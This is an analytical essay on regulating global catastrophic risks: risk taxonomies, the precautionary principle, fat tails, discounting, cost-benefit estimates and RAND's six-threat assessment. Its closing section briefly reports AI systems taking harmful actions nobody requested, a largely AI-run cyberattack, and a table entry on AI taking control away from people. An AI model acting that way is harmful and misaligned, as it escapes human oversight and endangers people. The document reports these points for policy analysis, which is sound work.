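Both the asteroid and the escaped virus begin with a single event. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to such events. They describe existential risk as a product of three factors:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the thing that kills people, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do so, and exposure is what brings the two together. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, weak buildings are the vulnerability, and building a city in an earthquake zone creates the exposure. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, reducing any one of them reduces the risk. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is useful as a reminder of what to look for, not for calculating risk. It also has exceptions. For example, stronger institutions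 would not help if a physics experiment somehow made this part of space uninhabitable.

Liu and colleagues divide vulnerability and exposure into four kinds, according to how people come to have them.

| Kind | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological: comes with being human on Earth | People need constant supplies of food, water and air | Supervolcanoes can erupt on the planet where everyone lives |
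| Passive: people fail to act, or create the exposure indirectly | No country has built a full asteroid defence | Overfishing depletes the seas |
| Active: people act without enough care, or create the exposure directly | Farmers worldwide rely on the same few crops | Farming and cities replace forests |
| Intentional: people keep the danger on purpose | Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false | States keep nuclear weapons to deter each other |

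The last three kinds of vulnerability match the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. Liu and colleagues think that law is of little use against ontological vulnerabilities and becomes more useful further down the table. However, intentional vulnerabilities may be the hardest to remove in practice, because somebody wants them. Nuclear deterrence, for example, works only if the weapons might be used.

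A list of hazards misses slow collapse because it contains only things that could destroy civilisation directly. A society might exhaust its soil, lose trust in its government and come to depend on a single crop. A drought or crop disease that it would once have survived could then destroy it, although neither would appear on a list of threats to civilisation. Liu and colleagues also fear that governments will deal with the listed hazards and then consider themselves safe.

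The historical evidence for this is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite Jared Diamond, who described past collapses as slow and complicated, and Niall Ferguson, who argued that civilisations can look stable for a long time and then fall suddenly. The two accounts are compatible if weakness builds up slowly until a small shock exposes it. But these civilisations covered only parts of the world, and people elsewhere carried on, so it is uncertain whether a connected world would behave the same way.

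The classification also excludes very little. Its examples of vulnerability include greeting customs, high birth rates and globalised diets. It lists AI as both an intentional vulnerability and an indirect exposure. Such overlaps are tolerable in research, but they would make it hard for a court to use the classification to decide who had broken the law.

Sorting threats by weak points is more useful when those points can be mapped. In 2021 Mani and colleagues identified "pinch points" where a volcanic eruption could hit several critical systems, such as shipping lanes and undersea cables, at once. Their work suggests that an eruption need not be enormous to cause worldwide disruption.

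Sundaram and Mani contrast two estimates of the risk from volcanic eruptions this century. Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord gave 1 in 10,000. These numbers measure different things, because Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Tambora's 1815 eruption was about as large as those Cassidy and Mani had in mind. It ruined harvests on several continents, but civilisation survived. Today's supply chains might cope less well, but that would need separate evidence.

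### What could one rule require of an asteroid and a laboratory?

All these schemes group very different dangers together, and a regulator might reasonably object that such a category is too mixed to use. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 lists as examples pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from new technologies. Sundaram and Mani find the criteria for choosing them unclear.

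The law can require a laboratory to obtain a licence, contain dangerous germs, report accidents and pay for any damage. These requirements can't be applied to an asteroid because it has no operator.

Different causes can have the same consequences. An asteroid impact, a huge eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider them together when deciding whether to invest in ways of producing food without sunlight. In *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sepasspour argues more broadly that policy too often deals with one such risk at a time and misses measures that would help against several.

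The benefit of combining threats depends on how likely each one is. Suppose the yearly chance of losing sunlight was 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 20,000 from a volcano and 1 in 1 million from an asteroid. The total would be about 1 in 950, so nuclear war alone would justify nearly all the spending. Avin and colleagues similarly warn that relevance to several threats does not automatically make a measure a priority. Asteroids and nuclear war can be grouped by their shared consequences, but a virus from a laboratory doesn't belong in that group because food grown without sunlight would do little to stop it.

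These threats are better linked by the ways responses to them fail. In UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council looked for features that such hazards share. According to the summary in *What could go wrong?*, these include the ability to bypass existing response systems, high uncertainty, responsibility split between national governments, and technological origins. An asteroid does not have technological origins, but both it and an escaped virus can threaten many countries at once, and a single government may be unable to deal with either.

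Governments already treat asteroids and pandemics in partly similar ways. In January 2025, astronomers calculated that a newly discovered asteroid, 2024 YR4, had more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. This passed an agreed threshold, so the International Asteroid Warning Network began sharing information with governments and organising further observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. The asteroid was far too small to threaten civilisation, but the warning system worked. International health rules likewise require governments to tell the World Health Organization about outbreaks that may become international emergencies. During Covid-19, however, countries mostly acted on their own.

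One rule could therefore require governments to name a responsible body, watch for each danger, and warn other countries once a danger passes a set threshold. The rule would cover asteroids, which need telescopes to monitor, as well as laboratories, which need inspectors. RAND (2024) took a similar approach in its assessment under the US Act. It covered six threats in one report and found shared problems, such as poorly coordinated governance, but also matched risk management to the nature of each hazard.

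### Which duties follow from each way of sorting

Duties for operators need a different basis. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort extinction risks partly by origin, separating natural risks from human ones and dividing the human ones by how many people cause them and whether those people foresee or intend the harm. Safety rules and insurance can reduce accidents, while reducing damage from the everyday activities of millions of people usually requires cooperation between countries. Some harm is hard to assign to anyone at the time, as with asbestos, which people used widely before they knew it was dangerous.

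| Way of sorting | Who could owe a duty | Possible duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Governments | Assess every threat above a threshold and name a body to deal with it | Nobody can measure the damage in advance |
| Origin | Laboratories, companies, armed forces | Prevent accidents and pay for damage | Natural threats have no operator |
| Means of spread | Banks, airlines, network operators | Report important links and be able to cut them quickly | Cutting links can also stop help from arriving |
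| Critical system | Suppliers of food, water and power | Keep reserves and test them against severe failures | Reserves cost money every year |
| Weak points | Governments, owners of infrastructure | Find and repair weaknesses, whatever might exploit them | Almost anything can count as a weakness |

Sorting threats by weak points might add the most to existing law. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Kemp and Rhodes mapped the rules for hazards and vulnerabilities. Drawing on that work, Sundaram and Mani report that international law covers several of the hazards, though usually without strong enforcement, and that governance of the underlying vulnerabilities is even less orderly.

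A single law could combine these approaches by using size to decide which threats to include and origin or means of spread to decide who must act. Laboratories would need licences because of the danger of an engineered pandemic, and governments would have to prepare for both pandemics and asteroids. Slow ecological decline would still fit badly, because millions of people contribute to it and there is no single moment when an official could raise the alarm. Lawmakers could limit fishing or soil loss, but those limits would be much like the environmental laws many countries already have.

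## Whether irreversible loss defeats cost–benefit analysis

A law could make one body responsible for asteroids and another for engineered viruses, and officials would still have to decide how much to spend on each. The ordinary method is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. The case for abandoning that method when a loss is permanent runs as follows:

1. Some losses are so complete that nobody can recover from them or receive compensation.
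2. Cost–benefit analysis works only when people can recover or receive compensation.
3. Regulators therefore need a different test for complete losses.

Human extinction would be a complete loss, because no survivors would be left to rebuild or be compensated. The collapse of civilisation is less clearly a complete loss, since survivors might rebuild over several centuries. A fatal accident is also a complete loss for the person who dies, yet regulators have applied cost–benefit analysis to fatal accidents for decades.

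Irreversibility alone does not defeat cost–benefit analysis. Officials can apply it to deaths because the value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk. They do the calculation before anyone knows who will die, and it does not depend on compensating the victims afterwards.

Cost–benefit analysis does have limits. Most people would want far more money per unit of risk to accept a 50% chance of death than to accept a tiny one. A regulator can therefore use the value of a statistical life to judge a measure that changes the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, but not to decide whether humanity should accept a 50% chance of extinction. Economists often defend the method on the grounds that people who lose from one policy usually gain from others, but this defence fails for extinction because there would be no later policies to compensate anyone.

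### Ruin under repetition

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues describe a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the game. They call this ruin, and they argue that even a tiny risk of it becomes a near certainty if people keep taking it. If the chance of ruin is *p* each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

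| Yearly risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Averages can hide the risk of irreversible loss. Suppose that one policy makes a country 5% richer each year but carries a 1% yearly risk of destroying it, while another makes it 3% richer with no such risk. After a century, average wealth is 48 times today's level under the risky policy and 19 times under the safe one. But the risky policy destroys the country in 63% of cases, and its average is higher only because the country ends up more than 130 times as rich in the cases where it survives.

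Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. But ruin is inevitable only if the risk stays high enough for long enough. If a yearly risk of 1% halved every decade, the chance of never being ruined would be about 82%. Nature also imposes some risk that no regulator can remove, so under the strict rule ruin would count as inevitable whatever the policy, and no policy would be better than another. Estimating how long ruin is likely to take is more useful. At a constant yearly risk of 1%, ruin takes an average of 100 years, and at 0.1% it takes 1,000 years.

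Ordinary risk limits do have a weakness when the same risk is repeated many times. HSE usually asks for no further precautions once a person's risk of death from an activity falls below 1 in a million per year. That works for chemical plants because each person lives near only a few of them. But suppose that 1,000 laboratories each had a 1 in a million yearly chance of releasing a virus that killed everyone. Each laboratory would look safe by itself, but everyone on Earth would face all 1,000 risks at once. The total would be about 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. Officials can account for this in a cost–benefit analysis if they add the risks together, but they would miss it if they applied the limit to each laboratory separately.

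### Precaution only for global ruin

Under the precautionary principle, lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Taleb and colleagues defend a strict version, under which anyone who proposes a dangerous activity must show with near certainty that it is safe. But they apply it only when the harm could be both worldwide and ruinous, and they leave everything else to ordinary risk management.

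Taleb and colleagues argue that governments can weigh the costs and benefits of small-scale nuclear energy. A reactor accident can do great damage, but the damage stays within a region and scientists have studied it for decades. Taleb and colleagues would reconsider if the world used nuclear energy on a very large scale.

Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops on the other side. These crops can breed with wild plants, and nobody can then recall the new genes. Farmers also grow a few varieties over huge areas. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified, and corn products are in many processed foods. They therefore want severe limits on such crops.

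The argument against genetically modified crops faces several objections. One is that farmers have always altered plants by breeding them. Taleb and colleagues reply that breeding changes plants gradually, and bad results die out locally before they can spread. Another is that potatoes and tomatoes reached Europe from the Americas without causing an ecological disaster. They reply that these plants had already survived a long process of selection, and that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the game safe.

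Supporters of modified crops also say these crops could reduce hunger and disease. "Golden rice", for example, contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A. Taleb and colleagues blame hunger mainly on bad economic and farming policies, and point out that there are other ways to supply vitamins.

These replies are good reasons to test new crops carefully, but they do not show that the crops could ruin civilisation. Many weeds have spread around the world without doing so. An engineered gene would have to destroy several unrelated food crops at once, or poison billions of people before anyone noticed, and Taleb and colleagues do not explain how either could happen. Their strongest point is the danger of planting one variety everywhere, but their example, the potato famine of the nineteenth century, involved no genetic engineering.

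A ban could also carry a small risk of ruin. If a new disease attacked the world's wheat, an engineered variety might be the quickest way to prevent mass starvation. When both choices might end in ruin, regulators can't use the strict rule to choose between them without comparing the probabilities.

Taleb and colleagues do treat some probabilities as zero in practice. They argue that life has survived trillions of natural variations over billions of years, so ordinary natural changes must be safe. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could only have evolved on a planet where life survived. The record also covers only past natural changes, so it doesn't help regulators decide how small the risk from a new technology must be before they can ignore it.

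The rule suits threats that people can avoid by not doing something. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a source of danger to adding new safeguards, which may have unexpected effects. That preference is little help against an asteroid, because people can't prevent an impact by giving up an activity.

### The trouble with infinity

Taleb and colleagues also argue that cost–benefit analysis fails because the harm from total destruction lasts forever and is therefore infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit could justify the risk.

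The same arithmetic makes it impossible to rank policies. Suppose a government could fund a programme that cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.01%. The expected loss is infinite with or without the programme, so the programme appears to achieve nothing. Subtracting one loss from the other does not help, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. The problem disappears if the loss is finite. If extinction counted as a loss of $80 quadrillion, or $10 million for each of 8 billion people, the programme would be worth about $8 quadrillion.

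The opposite absurdity arises when people can eliminate a risk altogether. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If extinction were infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of an impact were only 1 in 10^20.

Pamlin and Armstrong use the label "infinite impact" for extinction or a collapse without recovery, but do not mean it mathematically. A regulator could also stop multiplying probability by loss and choose the policy with the lowest chance of ruin. That rule would correctly prefer a 0.01% chance of ruin to a 10% chance, but it would again justify spending everything on the next tiny reduction.

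### Weitzman's fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman identified a subtler problem, which comes from not knowing how likely the worst outcomes are. His main example was global warming, but the reasoning applies to other catastrophes.

Worse outcomes are usually less likely. If their probability falls faster than the damage rises, the worst outcomes add little to the expected loss and an analyst can leave them out. If the probability falls more slowly, they can make up most of the expected loss.

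As outcomes become more extreme, their probability falls extremely fast under a bell curve but much more slowly under a fat-tailed distribution. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two curves for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C.

| Warming of at least | Chance under a bell curve | Chance under a fat tail |
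|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

The two curves are similar for the outcomes that scientists can study most easily, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000. (In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, so the figures are dated, but the contrast between the curves remains.)

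Weitzman then showed why tails tend to be fat. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its standard deviation, the usual measure of width, is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 3. If the standard deviation were certainly 1, an outcome at least 6 units above the average would have a chance of about 1 in a billion. Allowing for the wider curve raises this to about 1 in 440. More data help to locate the middle of the curve, but they are little help in estimating the chance of extremes that have never occurred.

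The last step is that an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the formula Weitzman used, with a typical level of risk aversion, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its present level. This value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman proved that, when the tail is fat, it rises faster than the probability of such poverty falls. There is then no upper limit to what people should give up today to secure a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

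An analyst can get rid of the infinity by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum. Weitzman linked this minimum to the value that people place on survival. If *λ* is that value, as a multiple of a person's present consumption, the typical setting gives:

minimum consumption = 1 / (1 + *λ*)

If *λ* is 100, roughly in line with estimates for an individual life, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption, and an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. If *λ* is 1,000, perhaps because the survival of civilisation is worth more than the sum of individual lives, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra unit is worth about a million times as much as today. The answer is now finite, but it depends heavily on *λ*, which nobody can observe.

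This is why Weitzman later dismissed infinity as "a side show". The lasting problem was that guesses about extreme outcomes could decide the result. He still considered cost–benefit analysis "valuable, even indispensable" for organising information, and wanted economists to show how their answers changed under different assumptions.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution was important, but concluded that the theorem held only under limited conditions. The 2010 draft sets these out more simply. Suppose that, as consumption *c* approaches zero, its probability falls in proportion to *c*^*k*. A smaller *k* means a fatter tail. If *α* measures people's aversion to risk, the value of extra consumption stays finite as long as:

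*α* < *k* + 1

A fat tail therefore produces an infinite result only if it is very fat or people are unusually averse to risk.

To estimate *k*, Nordhaus looked at the economic output of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including falls caused by wars, revolutions and collapsing commodity prices. Most estimates were around 4, although the worst disasters gave about 2.4. With *k* at 3, *α* would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considered higher than people's behaviour normally suggests, and Weitzman typically set *α* at 2.

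Nordhaus also used ice cores to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming, which would rule out the tail of more extreme warming. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes, however bad, would not help anyone choose between policies.

Weitzman (2009) accepted in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that Nordhaus had a valid point about how to combine studies of warming. But Weitzman found even a 2% chance of extreme warming disturbing, and thought that a limit on temperature would not limit the damage. Nordhaus had criticised the formula that represents people's aversion to risk because it could produce extreme results, yet used the same formula in climate models. Weitzman thought this showed how much those models depended on assumptions that nobody could check.

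Nordhaus has the better case against treating the expected loss as infinite, because Weitzman's theorem needs conditions that the evidence does not support, and no government has to accept an infinite answer. But Weitzman is more persuasive about how unreliable cost–benefit analysis is for such losses. Nordhaus's records cover countries that suffered while much of the world carried on and could trade with them or send aid. They include no collapse of the whole world economy, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely one is.

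### What discounting does to a catastrophe

A fat tail can make a remote possibility dominate the calculation. Discounting has the opposite effect and can reduce even a near-certain loss to almost nothing if it is far enough in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss 200 years away counts for about 0.3% of its size. The table applies different discount rates to an extinction in 200 years, again valued at $80 quadrillion.

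| Yearly discount rate | Share that still counts | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $80,000 trillion |
| 1.5% | 5% | $4,070 trillion |
| 3% | 0.3% | $217 trillion |
| 7% | 0.0001% | $0.1 trillion |

At 7%, it would not be worth spending even $110 billion today to prevent the certain death of everyone alive in 200 years.

At ordinary discount rates, small yearly risks of extinction also have little effect on the value of future benefits, as *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. A benefit of £1 a year forever is worth about £33 today at a rate of 3%. Adding a 0.1% chance each year that humanity dies out and the benefit stops lowers its value only to about £32. Without discounting, only that risk limits the total, and halving it would double the expected benefit from £1,000 to £2,000. The paper therefore uses a rate of zero in its main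 calculations.

The usual reasons for discounting are weaker in a catastrophe. People expect their descendants to be richer and expect investments to earn a return, but a collapse of civilisation would end both. An analyst who applies the normal rate is therefore assuming that growth will continue through the disaster. Weitzman found a similar assumption in a standard climate model by Nordhaus, in which 10°C of warming costs only 19% of world output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, people would then be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. (Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never intended the formula for such high temperatures.)

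Uncertainty about the right discount rate also increases the weight given to future losses. Suppose that 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct. A loss 200 years away counts for 14% of its size at 1% and almost nothing at 7%, so its average weight is about 7% of its size. A single discount rate of 1.35% would give the same result, well below the 4% average of the two rates. Weitzman had already shown that over very long periods the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

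Under standard cost–benefit analysis, a government can defend discounting a distant catastrophe either to almost nothing or hardly at all. The choice matters much less for a loss ten years away, because even a 7% annual discount rate only reduces its value by about half.

### The ordinary calculation

The American judge Richard Posner was one of the first to apply cost–benefit analysis to extinction. His 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* concerned very unlikely events that would do immense and sudden harm. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, Posner argued that the method was useful even though analysts could only estimate the probabilities and the damage within wide limits. He applied it to high-energy physics experiments, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. In 2007 Matheny applied it to asteroids and found that the benefit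 of halving the risk of an extinction-level impact this century far exceeded the cost.

The paper puts the yearly chance of such an impact at about 1 in 100 million. If extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, the expected loss is $800 million a year. That justifies spending on telescopes and some deflection research, but not spending a large share of the world's income. In this case, ordinary cost–benefit analysis gives a usable answer even though the possible loss is human extinction.

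The threats that people create are much more likely and justify far more spending. If the US has 340 million people and values a statistical life at $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. This calculation excludes people in other countries and future generations.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, build a more careful version of this argument. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next century, they combine a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for the next decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly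 ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
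2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the test even though Shulman and Thornley chose a low value for each life and a high discount rate. They estimate that about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. If they assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, and use less cautious values, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

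The weakest number is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit what people now know, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They do not derive this figure from a model of how each measure would work. At their cautious values, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. A cut of only 0.01 points would be worth $65 billion, far less than the package costs. The probabilities of the catastrophes are also matters of judgement.

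Part of the case does not depend on these guesses. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the US $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. Pandemics on that scale have happened, so regulators have at least some record to work from.

### The people the calculation leaves out

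Cost–benefit analysis mostly measures what people alive today would pay to protect themselves. By this measure, the death of all 8 billion people is only 1.6 times as bad as the death of 5 billion. But the survivors of a disaster that killed 5 billion could have descendants. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it would also prevent all future lives will find this estimate of its harm far too low.

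Shulman and Thornley respond that giving enormous weight to future lives would justify policies that voters would never accept. A government might have to cut pensions and health care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They also think that such a policy would achieve little more than one based on ordinary cost–benefit analysis, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each further measure tends to do less. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing extinction, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halved the first chance would cut the total by 0.5 percentage points. But if early detection had already halved the second, the same research would cut the total by only 0.25 points.

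This argument works less well for refuges where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe. A refuge would save hardly anyone alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary cost–benefit analysis, yet it might prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley propose asking people what they would pay for the sake of future generations. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

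The amount might depend heavily on how officials phrase the question. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

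### A test that nobody has to run

Irreversible loss does not defeat cost–benefit analysis. The method is useless if analysts treat the loss as infinite, and its answers are unreliable when they depend on events centuries away or on the unknown shape of a probability distribution's tail. For threats that could strike within a few decades, it can give finite answers that favour action under a wide range of assumptions. The main problem is that governments rarely use it for these threats.

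Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019. They also cite Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 on reducing the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. Spending may have grown since, but these sums were tiny compared with the benefits they find even in their cautious calculation.

American agencies have had to do cost–benefit analyses of major regulations since the Reagan administration. But that duty begins when an agency proposes a rule. If no agency is responsible for a threat, nobody proposes a rule, so nobody does the analysis. Making the test stricter would not change this. A legal category could change it if it required a named body to estimate the combined risk from all sources, publish the result under several assumptions about the worst outcomes, and compare it with what the government spends.

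## Regulating without past cases or reliable probabilities

A body that estimated threats to civilisation would soon run short of evidence. Ordinary regulators get much of their evidence from accidents. After the Flixborough explosion, for example, the British chemical industry wrote new guidance on control rooms. Nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that ended civilisation. One argument for a separate category is therefore that trial and error cannot work for such threats, so governments need regulation that works the first time.

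### What smaller failures can teach

Nobody could learn from human extinction, and survivors of a collapse might have no institutions left to apply the lessons. But regulators also learn from near misses, smaller events of the same kind, and partial failures in which some safeguards broke and others held, and how much they learn from these depends on the threat.

Scientists can learn a great deal about asteroid impacts because small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones, and craters record the large impacts of the past. The alarm over the asteroid 2024 YR4, which could not have ended civilisation, let officials practise warning governments. NASA has also tested one way of deflecting an asteroid in space. Smaller volcanic eruptions also help scientists understand large ones, but nobody has a credible method of preventing a supereruption.

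Past pandemics are a good guide to future natural ones. Covid-19 exposed weak national plans and poor coordination between countries, and governments can correct both before a worse disease arrives. An engineered germ is harder to prepare for, because its makers could give it properties that no natural disease has had, or release it in many cities at once. Climate change causes damage gradually, so governments can adjust their policies over time, unless the climate passes a tipping point that nobody recognised in time.

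Near misses are hardest to interpret for nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. Engineers could fix the fault, but the incident can be read as evidence that human judgement is a reliable safeguard or that the world was lucky.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is compatible with very different yearly chances of nuclear war. If the yearly chance were 2%, there would still be about a 1 in 5 chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war, and an 87% chance of one in the next century. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, 81 years without a nuclear war would be almost certain, and the chance of one in the next century would be only 1%.

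The argument from learning is therefore weak for asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics, but much stronger for nuclear war and engineered germs, where the first large failure could be the worst and smaller failures may not resemble it.

### RAND's assessment of six threats

A 2022 American law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Their agencies commissioned it from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit organisation, runs for the Department of Homeland Security. The department published the assessment around the start of November 2024, and *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) discussed its conclusions about two weeks later.

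*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on six threats named in the law. Its main database search, for work published between January 2013 and September 2023, found 251 papers on climate change, 178 on asteroids and comets, 88 on AI and only 16 on supervolcanoes.

They then asked the same questions about each threat: what could cause it, what harm it would do, how good the evidence was, whether the risk would change in the next decade, and what could reduce it. They counted four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed few people could still be catastrophic if it destroyed the institutions everyone relied on.

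| Threat | Main consequences | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to ecosystems, then deaths and social instability | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they occur; limited on when, where and their global effects | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | Global destruction, possibly extinction | 30 m across: every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3 km: every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects | Constant or falling |
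| Climate change | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust temperature forecasts for the near term; weak on tipping points | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, perhaps billions of indirect ones, possibly extinction | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemics | Mass illness and death, social and economic disruption | No single figure | Strong for natural pandemics; little for laboratory accidents or engineered germs | Rising |
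| AI | Makes other threats worse; could destabilise society or take control away from people | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

These figures describe different things. A supereruption every 15,000 years is a chance of about 0.7% per century, and the chance of an impact by a 3 km asteroid is about 0.001%. Both estimates come from physical evidence about past events. The range for nuclear war comes from the opinions and models of different researchers. The figure for warming above 4°C is far below those in Weitzman's table, which drew on older science and described the eventual effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

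None of the figures gives the chance that civilisation would collapse. Scientists can estimate how often huge volcanoes erupt, but not whether societies would survive the lost harvests. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in current knowledge of how a catastrophe might lead to collapse or extinction, and of whether people would recover from a collapse.

### Why RAND did not rank the threats by probability

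Willis and colleagues at RAND decided against centring their assessment on expected loss, partly because they lacked evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand the causes of extreme climate change. Analysts often ask experts for estimates when data are missing, but the team would have had little confidence in those estimates.

The other reason was that the threats arise from very different processes. One depends on orbits, another on decisions by a few heads of government. In their view, a single number for each would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They preferred to trace how each disaster could unfold, which shows where knowledge is weakest and where people could intervene.

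This is a reasonable way to understand a threat, but it is not enough for deciding how to divide a government's budget. A government that spends ten times as much on pandemics as on volcanoes is making an unstated judgement about their relative importance. Officials can make that judgement explicit without pretending to know the probability of a catastrophe. They can calculate how likely it would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, then ask experts whether the true probability is plausibly higher. Experts may agree on this even when their probability estimates differ by a factor of 100.

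Willis and colleagues made five recommendations. Governments should:

- build comprehensive risk assessments into how they manage these threats
- fund coordinated research to reduce the uncertainty and find better countermeasures
- write plans now for threats with adequate evidence
- cooperate internationally on threats with global effects
- plan for several possible futures where the uncertainty will not go away

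They matched these measures to the evidence and to how far the damage would spread. Existing emergency plans could cover small asteroids and the local effects of an eruption. Large asteroids and natural pandemics also need international cooperation. For AI, extreme climate change and deliberate pandemics, they recommended scenarios, games and exercises that include policymakers.

These differences make unknown probability a poor basis for the proposed category. It would exclude large asteroids and supereruptions, whose probabilities can be estimated. Deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the possible outcomes, also affects many decisions that have little to do with the end of civilisation, such as how high to build a city's flood defences. A law could require special methods for deeply uncertain risks, but it would cover a different set of dangers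 from one on threats to civilisation.

All six threats do share uncertainty about whether civilisation would recover. But this uncertainty follows from the size of the disaster, so a category based on it would be based on size.

### Evidence on AI since 2024

As of 2024, RAND had found little empirical evidence on AI, and its database searches ended in 2023. Researchers and companies have since recorded misuse of AI systems, as well as harmful actions that the systems took without anyone requesting them.

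In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the AI company Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over the following months, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse.

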